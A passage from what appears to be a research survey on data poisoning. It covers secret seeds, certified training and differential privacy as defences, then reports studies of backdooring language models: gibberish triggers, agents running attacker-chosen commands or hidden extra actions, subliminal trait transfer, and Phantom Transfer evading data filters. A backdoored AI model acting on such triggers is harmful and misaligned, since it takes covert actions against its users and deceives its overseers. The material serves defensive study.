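For any one dataset and input, this gives the label 1 with the same probability as before. But now any $u$ that makes the learner fail on one dataset also makes it fail on every dataset where failure is more likely. Suppose the correct label is 1, and the attacker can produce two datasets, with $p_S(x)$ equal to 0.7 and 0.6. The learner fails on the first when $u > 0.7$ and on the second when $u > 0.6$. The second dataset works for the attacker whenever the first does, so the attacker should use the second whatever $u$ is, and wins 40% of the time. If the two failures were independent, an attacker who saw the random bits could pick whichever dataset worked and would win 58% of the time.

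The same argument covers any number of datasets within the attacker's budget. When the correct label is 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{S'} \mathbf{1}\{u > p_{S'}(x)\}\Big] = \Pr\big(u > \min_{S'} p_{S'}(x)\big) = \max_{S'}\big(1 - p_{S'}(x)\big).$$

The left side is the error when the attacker sees $u$, and the right side is the first learner's error when its random bits are secret. If the correct label is 0, the attacker instead wants the dataset with the largest $p_{S'}(x)$, and the rest of the argument is the same. The theorem states only that the second learner's error is no larger, but the proof shows the two errors are equal.

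In the coin problem, the second learner draws a cutoff uniformly from the range of width $w$ and guesses heads if the share of heads reaches it. Once the cutoff is drawn, the rule is deterministic and the attacker can see the cutoff, but the attacker has already picked the coin. If the cutoff turns out to be 53%, the attacker's best coin would have been one that lands heads 53% of the time, but it is too late to switch. An attacker who knew $u$ before picking the distribution could still force an error close to 1.

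Seeing $u$ lets this attacker know in advance whether the attack will succeed, but doesn't help it choose poisons. Knowing the outcome is useless in the game because the target is fixed. A real attacker who could choose among several targets, or wait for another training run, would benefit from seeing $u$ even with this learner.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover ordinary training

The theorem shows only that a learner with this property exists. There is no reason to expect the property in ordinary neural network training, where nothing makes failures on different datasets occur with the same seeds. One set of poisons may succeed with a seed on which another set fails.

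An attacker who sees the seed and can reproduce the run exactly could try several sets of poisons and keep one that works. In Huang and colleagues' test on one bird, each of six sets succeeded on about half of the victims. If the sets failed independently, at least one would work on about 98% of seeds. The true figure could be much lower, because the sets may well fail on the same seeds.

A victim could in principle apply the construction to neural networks. Here $p_S(x)$ is the share of seeds for which the trained network labels $x$ as 1, and the victim could estimate it by training many networks on the same data. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point could take 2,500 training runs. Those runs also use random bits, and an attacker who saw them could look for poisoned data on which the estimate is wrong. The proof avoids this problem by using the exact probability.

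Common sources of randomness in training may give little protection. Gao and colleagues tested several kinds of model against targeted poisoning and found that dropout applied to the inputs did not help. More accurate models, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. Gao and colleagues suggest that complex models fit the training data more closely, which makes it easier for an attacker to change the prediction on one chosen input.

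### Attackers who can't see the training data

So far, the attacker has seen the whole clean sample, which is itself drawn at random. In the coin problem, this knowledge hardly matters. Suppose an attacker can't see the 100 fair tosses but knows that the target is heads, and turns each head into a tail with 20% probability. This changes 10 tosses on average and makes the majority vote wrong 97% of the time, about as often as before.

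In other problems, seeing the sample matters a great deal. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) compare an attacker who sees the sample with one who knows only the learning algorithm and the data distribution. They study feature selection, the task of finding which of many measured features affect an outcome, such as which genes affect the severity of a disease. A drug company might want to make an irrelevant gene look important.

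The learner is LASSO, a form of linear regression that chooses coefficients $\theta$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\|Y - X\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{2\lambda}{n}\,\|\theta\|_1,$$

where $X$ holds the features and $Y$ the outcomes. The second term penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, and the learner selects the features that remain. The attacker adds $k$ examples of limited size and wins if the selection changes.

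Deng and colleagues prove that the gap between the two attackers can be arbitrarily wide. For any $k$, there is a problem with normally distributed data in which the attacker who sees the sample wins at least 99% of the time, while no attacker without the sample wins more than 1% of the time. With thousands of irrelevant features, one will probably correlate with the outcome by chance, almost strongly enough for LASSO to select it. A few poisons can then get it selected. An attacker who sees the sample can find this feature, but an attacker who doesn't can't distinguish it from the other irrelevant features. The limit on the size of each poison also prevents the attacker from promoting every feature at once.

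An attacker who sees only part of the training data may not be able to identify the most vulnerable feature. Deng and colleagues found that seeing half of the data wasn't enough in tests on two genetic datasets, one with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes. On images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, the number of poisoned examples needed fell faster as the attacker saw more. The researchers suggest that this security benefit is another reason for organizations to keep training data private.

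They also sketch a proof for classification with lines through the origin of a plane. With a share $\varepsilon$ of poisons, an attacker who sees the sample can cause an error of order $\varepsilon$, while one who doesn't can cause at most order $\varepsilon^2$. The attacker with the sample first works out where the true boundary is, then places every poison on it with the wrong label. The attacker without the sample doesn't know the true boundary either, because it is drawn at random after the poisons are fixed. The gap therefore comes from not knowing the task as well as not knowing the sample, whereas in the LASSO result both attackers know the distribution.

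*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) concludes that attackers who see the sample and attackers who don't are equally powerful, in the sense that a learner can solve the same tasks against either. This seems to contradict the result of Deng and colleagues, but the two are compatible because the equivalence lets the victim switch to a different algorithm when the attacker can see the data. Deng and colleagues hold the algorithm fixed, so their attacker can exploit a weakness of LASSO on one particular sample.

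## Defenses that assume the attacker knows the whole procedure

The block-voting learners in the previous section keep their guarantees even when the attacker knows how they work. Cryptographers have long asked the same of ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret. A method makes a poor secret because many people need to know it and, if it leaks, it is harder to replace than a key.

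A defense that works only while the training procedure is secret may fail once the attacker learns that procedure, including the defense itself. Four-way mixup, for example, stopped nearly all attacks that weren't designed to counter it, but fewer than half of those that were.

### Whether a seed can act as a key

A random seed has some of the properties of a cryptographic key. The victim can draw it after collecting the data, keep it hidden, and easily draw another for the next run. The seed doesn't have to stay secret for long, because the attacker can't change the poisons once the victim has the data. Learning the seed after that helps the attacker only if the victim reuses it on newly collected data.

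An enemy without the key learns almost nothing from a message encrypted with a good cipher, but nobody designed ordinary training to make poisons fail when the attacker doesn't know the seed. More than half of Xu and colleagues' attacks fooled all eight victims, each of which used a different seed. If an attack works with 95% of seeds, hiding the seed can save the victim in at most 5% of runs, however unpredictable the seed is.

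Victims can respond by assuming that the attacker also knows the seed and proving that no set of poisons within a given budget would change a prediction. Alternatively, they can redesign training so that the attack's success depends on a random secret.

### Certified training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* takes the first approach. It assumes the attacker knows the architecture, initial weights, data, batch order and hyperparameters. The victim computes a range for each weight, and this range contains every value the attacker could cause the weight to take.

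At the start of training, each range is a single number, the initial weight. At each step, the algorithm finds the smallest and largest gradient that each example could produce, given the current ranges. It then assumes that up to $n$ examples in the batch are poisons and adds the worst $n$ changes they could cause. This gives a lower limit $\Delta_L$ and an upper limit $\Delta_U$ on the average gradient. With learning rate $a$, the new range for a weight is

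$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - a\,\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - a\,\Delta_L.$$

After the last step, the victim uses the ranges to bound the model's score for each class. If one class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no permitted poisoning could have changed the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which the victim can prove this way that the model gives the correct label.

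An attacker who can replace examples with anything could make a single gradient arbitrarily large, so the victim has to change the training procedure to clip every gradient. If the attacker can only make limited changes, the algorithm works with the victim's ordinary training procedure.

The ranges are always wide enough, but they can be much too wide. For example, suppose the one-number model from the first section starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the attacker can put the poison anywhere between 0 and 100. The update subtracts a tenth of $w - m$ from $w$, so $w$ appears twice. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as separate numbers, so it allows one to be at the top of its range while the other is at the bottom.

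| Steps | Width of the range $w$ can actually reach | Width of the computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.59 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 7.14 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 116 |

The true width levels off at 1, but the computed width after $t$ steps is $1.1^t - 1$, which keeps growing. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) points out the same problem for neural networks, where interval arithmetic can only widen the ranges, even if training has converged.

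The algorithm further loosens its bounds by letting the attacker poison a different set of $n$ examples for each weight, which is impossible with a real dataset. It also allows $n$ poisoned examples in every batch, although a certificate for the whole dataset covers only $n$ in total.

### What the certificates cover

To keep the ranges narrow, the experiments in the 2024 paper used very short training and large batches.

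| Data | Examples | Epochs | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| household electricity use | 2,049,280 | 1 | 10,000 |
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3 | 60,000 |
| retinal scans | 97,477 | 2 | 6,000 |
| driving video | 31,573 | 2 | 10,000 |

On MNIST, each batch was the whole dataset, so three epochs meant only three updates. For the retinal scans and driving video, the experimenters started from a pretrained network and trained only its last layer or layers. Wider and deeper networks gave looser bounds, and higher learning rates also loosened the bounds as training went on.

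The retinal model classified scans as normal or abnormal. Half of each batch came from a rare disease class that the attacker might have poisoned. Against mislabeled scans, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the pretrained model's accuracy until the attacker could poison about 600 of the 6,000 scans in a batch. That is a large number, but the attacker could influence only one layer. Backdoors were much harder to rule out, because the attacker can also alter the test image. Even with no poisoned training data, changing each pixel by 0.009 was enough to push certified accuracy below 50%.

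Lorenz and colleagues reduced the slack by solving each training step exactly. They use an optimization program to find the smallest and largest value each weight could have after the step, so a weight $w$ can't be at the top and bottom of its range at once. They compared the method's certified accuracy with that of FullCert, an earlier interval method of theirs, on Two-Moons, a simple dataset of points in two interlocking half-circles, when the attacker could slightly change every training point.

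| Largest change to each coordinate | 2024 certified-training method | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

MIBP-Cert's exact steps made no difference for tiny changes but helped considerably for larger ones. On a breast cancer dataset, a change of 0.001 lowered certified accuracy from 95% to 94% with MIBP-Cert and to 83% with FullCert. A change of 0.01 lowered it to 51% with MIBP-Cert and 38% with FullCert.

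MIBP-Cert still reduces the result to a separate range for each weight after every step. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured how much precision this loses in *Abstract Gradient Training*. They trained a model with ten weights for 14 steps on 128 points, and let the attacker flip one label. Interval arithmetic gave ranges with a total width of 339.7 in about two seconds. Solving each step exactly, one at a time, reduced the width to 198.5. Solving all 14 steps as one problem reduced it to 15.3, but took 54 minutes. Most of the excess width therefore came from discarding, between steps, information about how the weights depend on one another and on the poisoned data.

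*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also includes the final test of the model in the optimization problem, so the solution gives both the strongest possible attack and an exact limit on the damage. The experiments used linear models and at most 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the strongest attack only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. For larger budgets, it still gave a valid but looser limit.

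These certificates apply to one seed, which the attacker may know, so a victim who retrains with another seed has to compute the bounds again. They also assume that each poison replaces a clean example in the batch order. An attacker who adds an example can break this assumption, because shuffling software usually produces a completely different order when the dataset's size changes, even with the same seed. Finally, the certificates assume a fixed number of steps. Poisons can affect when training stops under a patience rule, so the victim would need a certificate for every step at which the run might end.

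Keeping the batch order secret can strengthen the guarantee. Sosnin and colleagues note that if the attacker doesn't know the order and the poisons are spread evenly at random, the victim can bound how many are likely to land in any one batch. The electricity dataset, for example, has about 205 batches. An attacker who knows the order could put 100 poisons in one batch, but with a secret random order, the chance that any batch contains more than five of them is below 1%. The victim could then compute the ranges for five poisons per batch instead of 100, and accept a small chance that the certificate is wrong. This certificate depends on keeping the seed secret.

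Block voting often gives stronger guarantees than certified training. On MNIST with flipped labels, deep partition aggregation, which applies block voting to neural networks, certified more predictions than Sosnin and colleagues' interval method in every test. But it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds. The victim also has to deploy the whole ensemble, whereas certified training analyzes a single model.

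### Noise as a secret key

Differentially private training was developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. It adds enough randomness that changing one record has little effect on the probability of any result. Let $M(D)$ be the random model that comes from training on $D$. Pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy requires that, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $S$,

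$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in S].$$

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a defense. We can treat an attacker who poisons $k$ examples as changing them one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ changes multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

Suppose that without poisons, 1% of training runs produce a scanner that passes the attacker's bag. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten poisons can multiply this rate by at most 2.7, raising it to 2.7%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the maximum factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which puts the limit far above 100% and so gives no useful protection. Keeping the factor at 2.7 against 500 poisons, a common budget in the CIFAR-10 experiments, would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.002.

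A victim who trains many private models and takes a majority vote can get a firmer guarantee. If 99% of runs give the right label, the attacker has to raise the share of wrong answers from 1% to 50%. The attacker needs at least 40 poisoned examples to do this at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but possibly only four at $\varepsilon = 1$.

Most private training of neural networks uses DP-SGD, which is gradient descent with clipped and noisy gradients. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, because it allows an extra probability $\delta$ on the right-hand side of the definition. For $k$ poisons, the extra term grows to

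$$\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

With ten poisons, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this adds less than 0.02 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues' attacker knows the data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise that the victim will draw. The guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing that draw. Suppose a victim publishes the average of 100 numbers, each of which must lie between 0 and 1. Half are zeros and half are ones. Changing one number moves the average by at most 0.01, so adding Laplace noise (whose distribution has a sharp peak and exponential tails) with a scale of 0.1 gives $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The attacker can change ten numbers and wants the published result to fall between 0.600 and 0.601.

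Without poisons, this happens 0.18% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the noise can at best move the average to about 0.6, which raises the chance to 0.5%, in line with the factor of 2.7. An attacker who knows the noise can choose the ten numbers to compensate for it. They can move the average anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, so they succeed whenever the noise is between 0 and about 0.2, which is 43% of the time. The algorithm and $\varepsilon$ are the same in both cases, but the guarantee fails in the second because the attacker knows the noise.

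Seeing the random bits doesn't help an attacker against the learner in the previous section, but that learner depends on a special construction that DP-SGD lacks. A victim who relies on private training therefore needs an unpredictable seed and must keep it secret until the data is final.

### How private training performs against attacks

Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private versions of logistic and ridge regression. Their best attack selected and adjusted the poisons using many random draws of the privacy noise, much as other attackers average over seeds or crops. It generally beat attacks that ignored the noise. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model rate a poor wine highly. With $\varepsilon = 1$, changing 100 of 1,598 training examples moved the prediction substantially closer to the attacker's target.

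The attacks usually did less damage than the bound allowed. Ma and colleagues suggest that either stronger attacks exist or the bound is too pessimistic for these learners. With 100 poisoned examples, the gap narrowed when they weakened the privacy guarantee from $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 0.5.

DP-SGD can also help when its formal guarantee is useless. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that poisons tend to produce larger gradients than clean examples, and in different directions. Clipping limits the size of these gradients, and noise makes their direction matter less. In tests with attackers who knew the training procedure, DP-SGD halved the damage from random label flipping and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poison. Attackers who used several poisons needed more of them to succeed.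 DP-SGD did little against one strong availability attack, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic. An attacker who designs poisons specifically for clipped and noisy gradients might do better.

On CIFAR-10, the noise needed to stop most Witches' Brew attacks lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) aims to prove stronger guarantees from the same amount of noise. A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test input, so the victim randomizes both and needs one guarantee that covers them together. A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describes each source of randomness only roughly, and the imprecision accumulates when the victim combines them. The 2026 method instead records the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$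 and combines these curves numerically. It also treats added and removed examples separately, which gives a provably stronger guarantee than treating them alike. The experiments, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, combined noise on the test image with either DP-SGD or deep partition aggregation. Tighter accounting can certify more predictions without adding noise, but it can't recover the accuracy already lost to noise.

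### Whether the worst case is worth preparing for

A certificate from certified training covers every poisoned dataset within the budget, however the attacker chose it. If none of those datasets changes the prediction, no attacker within that budget can change it, whether or not they know every weight at every step. The victim therefore doesn't have to guess what the attacker knows about the training run. By contrast, an experiment in which an ill-informed attacker fails is no evidence that a better-informed one would fail.

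This argument covers only the attacker's knowledge. The guarantee does not apply to an attacker who has twice the assumed number of poisons, even one who knows nothing about the run. Private training also excludes an attacker who has seen the noise, so its worst case is an attacker who knows everything about the method except the noise.

The objection is stronger when applied to what the victim gives up for a certificate. The victim may have to train for three steps instead of thousands, use a smaller model, or accept less accurate predictions, partly to rule out attacks that nobody could carry out. Failing to get a certificate may also be weak evidence of actual danger. In the experiments with exact certification, earlier methods with looser bounds certified 0% accuracy in every setting because the datasets were too small for them.

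For now, certified training makes most sense for a victim who fine-tunes a layer or two on data from an outside source, as in the retinal-scan test. For larger networks trained from scratch, block voting is more practical if the victim has enough computing power to train and run many models. Private training is easiest to justify when the victim already needs it to protect people's records, because it then also provides resistance to a handful of poisons without any extra work.

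## Poisoning language models without knowing the training run

Most of the clean-label attacks in earlier sections need a surrogate, but an attacker can often plant a backdoor in a language model without one. The attacker supplies many texts in which the trigger leads to the chosen behavior, and the victim's model learns the connection during training.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developers fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker might poison either stage.

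### Why repeated examples need less knowledge

Witches' Brew has to optimize its poisons to match the attacker's gradient, but a consistent backdoor example roughly matches it from the start. If $x$ is a text with the trigger and $y$ is the response the attacker wants, the victim's training loss on the example is

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

and the attacker's own loss is the same quantity, averaged over other texts with the trigger. The two gradients should therefore point in similar directions whatever the weights are. As with mislabeled images, the attacker only has to assume that the victim's training will fit the examples.

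A small model shows why the number of poisons could matter more than their share of the data. Suppose one weight, $u$, responds only to the trigger. It starts at 0, and each poison closes 2% of the remaining gap to 1. After $n$ poisons,

$$u = 1 - 0.98^n,$$

which is 0.87 for 100 poisons and 0.99 for 250. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it leaves $u$ alone, and the result is the same with a million clean documents or a billion. In a real network, the same weights serve many purposes, and clean training can wear the connection away. The share of poison matters little only as long as that erosion is slow.

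### 250 documents at every size

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. In each of these eight setups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained with three random seeds for each number of documents, producing 72 models in total.

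The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output on 300 test prompts, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest one, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's. With 500 documents, the backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training in all the models, and the ranges across seeds overlapped.

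This attacker didn't need to know the model's size, the amount of clean data or the seed. But the models were all similar transformers, so the experiment gives little evidence about an unusual architecture or optimizer.

### Where the poisons land in the run

An attacker who posts documents on the web can't choose when they will appear in the model's training. To test whether the timing matters, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German.

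Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisons in each affected batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). The total number of poisons the model had seen largely determined the success rate. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but the model needed more poisons when each batch contained a higher share of them. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. An optimizer such as Adam could have this effect because it rescales each update, so a batch with 500 poisons may move the weights little further than one with 100. A real attacker would rarely get 100 poisons into one batch of 1,024, and random shuffling helps the attack by spreading the poisons out.

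The starting checkpoint hardly mattered. Souly and colleagues began poisoning after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of the 143,000 training steps, using the same low learning rate each time. Four batches of only poisons were enough from every starting point. About the same number were needed with the learning rates that Pythia's developers originally used, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

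### Fine-tuning through a closed interface

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisons the attack needed. According to an equation they fitted to the results, the number needed for an 80% success rate rises from about 30 to 34. They warn that other equations could fit equally well.

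The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, which let them set the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier but hid the fine-tuning method. The German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, although most results for the largest dataset come from a single run. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples on GPT-3.5-Turbo than on Llama, and the researchers could not find out why because of the hidden settings.

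The learning rate affected the number of poisons needed much more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples, lowering GPT-3.5-Turbo's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised that number from 20 to 90. An attacker can write these poisons without knowing the learning rate, but needs some idea of it to judge how many are enough.

The position of the poisons mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. They worked best when shuffled among the clean examples. If all the poisons came first, the clean examples that followed largely removed the backdoor. If they came last, 100 poisons worked well at a constant learning rate, but much worse if the learning rate had fallen by then. Yet 20 poisons could have an effect at the beginning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but guess that clean fine-tuning makes the behavior harder to learn.

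### What later training removes

A backdoor that works right after the model has trained on the poisons may be gone by the time the developer releases the model. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poisons had been spread out, but three settings were too few to establish a rule. In Llama, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisons brought the rate close to zero.

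As a stand-in for realistic post-training, which they didn't test, they trained models that had the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate to below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's almost to zero. This test favors the victim because the new examples directly oppose the backdoor's behavior. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would train against its behavior only by luck or because safety training covers it anyway.

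Other results fit that explanation. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests (90 of 4,500) gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, summarized in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data to cause four behaviors. Three of them (gibberish, false beliefs and leaked prompts) measurably persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and gibberish did so even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, persisted less well, and safety training directly opposes it.

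Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their attacker can only add text to the pretraining data and doesn't know the architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the clean data, the optimizer or the finished model's conversation format. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker chose.

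The table gives average success rates after all training, with the range over three seeds. One type of trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was ordinary text that a user's request might contain.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) |

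A prompt counts as a success in these figures if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. In single attempts, the largest model's rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The wide ranges for the middle model size are another example of the seed mattering most when an attack is just strong enough to work.

Supervised fine-tuning made this backdoor stronger. In the largest model, success with the ordinary trigger rose from an average of 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0%, probably because the model first had to learn the conversation format. Preference training and reinforcement learning then had little further effect. The preference data concerned harmless conversation, so it may have taught the model little about which commands to run.

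Later training therefore seems most likely to remove a backdoor when it teaches against the same behavior, though harmless examples alone also removed the backdoor from Llama. Hu and colleagues point out that developers increasingly add a stage with more high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and that nobody knows how this stage affects poisons.

### Behaviors that need more poisons

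The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every backdoor. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, covering all three model sizes and both kinds of trigger, and the finished agents never ran the attacker's command. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model ran it on 1.4% of prompts. Running a command is more complex than producing gibberish, and the behavior also had to survive three more stages of training, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made the attack harder.

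It also doesn't settle whether this behavior depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, middle and large models, which were trained on different amounts of clean data. Each figure comes from one seed, and in the main experiment, changing only the seed moved the large model's result between 3.8% and 20.0%.

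*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point from 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor made an agent take a hidden extra action alongside the one the user had requested. The paper assumes an attacker who controls training and publishes the model, but its experiments varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately, so the results also bear on data poisoning. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples didn't predict whether a model learned the backdoor, but it did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden, because models that saw more poisoned than clean examples often took the extra action without the trigger.

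Near the threshold, four runs with the same data but different seeds had success rates between 23% and 99.7%, though their final training losses differed by at most 0.007. Even an attacker who could watch the victim's loss couldn't have told from it which runs had learned the backdoor.

Other thresholds are much lower. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) fine-tunes only a small add-on to the model, and its backdoor worked reliably with 15 poisoned examples in a 7-billion-parameter model and 23 in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also reports a roughly constant number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning, for both open and closed models. "Near-constant" therefore applies when the amount of clean data or the size of the model changes. Across different behaviors and training methods, the number has ranged from 15 to more than 1,000 in fine-tuning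 alone, so an attacker targeting a new behavior would have to run trials to find the number needed.

Trials on small models can also mislead. For the gibberish attack, a trial on a 600-million-parameter model would have correctly predicted the outcome on a 13-billion-parameter one. But for the agent backdoor, the result was 13.1% on the smallest model and 92.7% on the largest, so a trial on the smallest would have badly underestimated the backdoor's effect on the largest.

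### When the base model matters

Some attacks on language models use poisoned data that contains no example of the intended behavior, and these may require the attacker to know much more about the victim's model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with a preference for some animal generated data with no reference to that animal, such as sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the data acquired the preference, but the effect didn't carry over between independently initialized models.

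A simplified version of their explanation shows why a shared starting point would help. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the shared base model and $\theta_0 + d$ the teacher's weights, with $d$ small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $Jd$, where $J$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step is a positive multiple of $J^\top J d$, and

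$$d^\top J^\top J d = \|Jd\|^2 \ge 0.$$

So the step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student starts from other weights, because the difference between the two models is then no longer small.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't necessary. They trained many pairs of small models from the Pythia and OLMo families on number sequences. They then compared each student's probability of naming its teacher's preferred animal with that of control students, whose teachers had no preference.

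| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| one Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column leaves out the students that failed to beat the controls, so the average effect between different models is even smaller. Tang and colleagues also searched over many training settings to see whether transfer could happen at all, whereas an attacker doesn't get to choose the student's settings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer is weak because a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model. An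 attacker using number sequences therefore still benefits greatly from knowing the victim's exact base model.

### Phantom Transfer

Ordinary language seems to carry traits between models better than numbers do. Phantom Transfer, an attack by Draganov and colleagues, gives a model a favorable view of a chosen person, country or religion by training it on short answers to everyday questions. The answers don't openly mention the target. Two teacher models, Google's Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each produced datasets, and the researchers fine-tuned four student models on them: Gemma-3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo-2. The attack worked in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target. One exception was Stalin, for whom GPT-4.1 couldn't produce an effective dataset.

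The success rate is the share of 50 questions, such as requests to name a favorite leader, on which the model names the target. It was near zero after training on clean data and varied unpredictably after poisoning. With datasets from Gemma-3, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defenses that filter or rewrite the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named each target after three of these defenses were applied. The baseline was removing a random tenth of the data. The informed judge was another language model that was told the target and how the attack worked.

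| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

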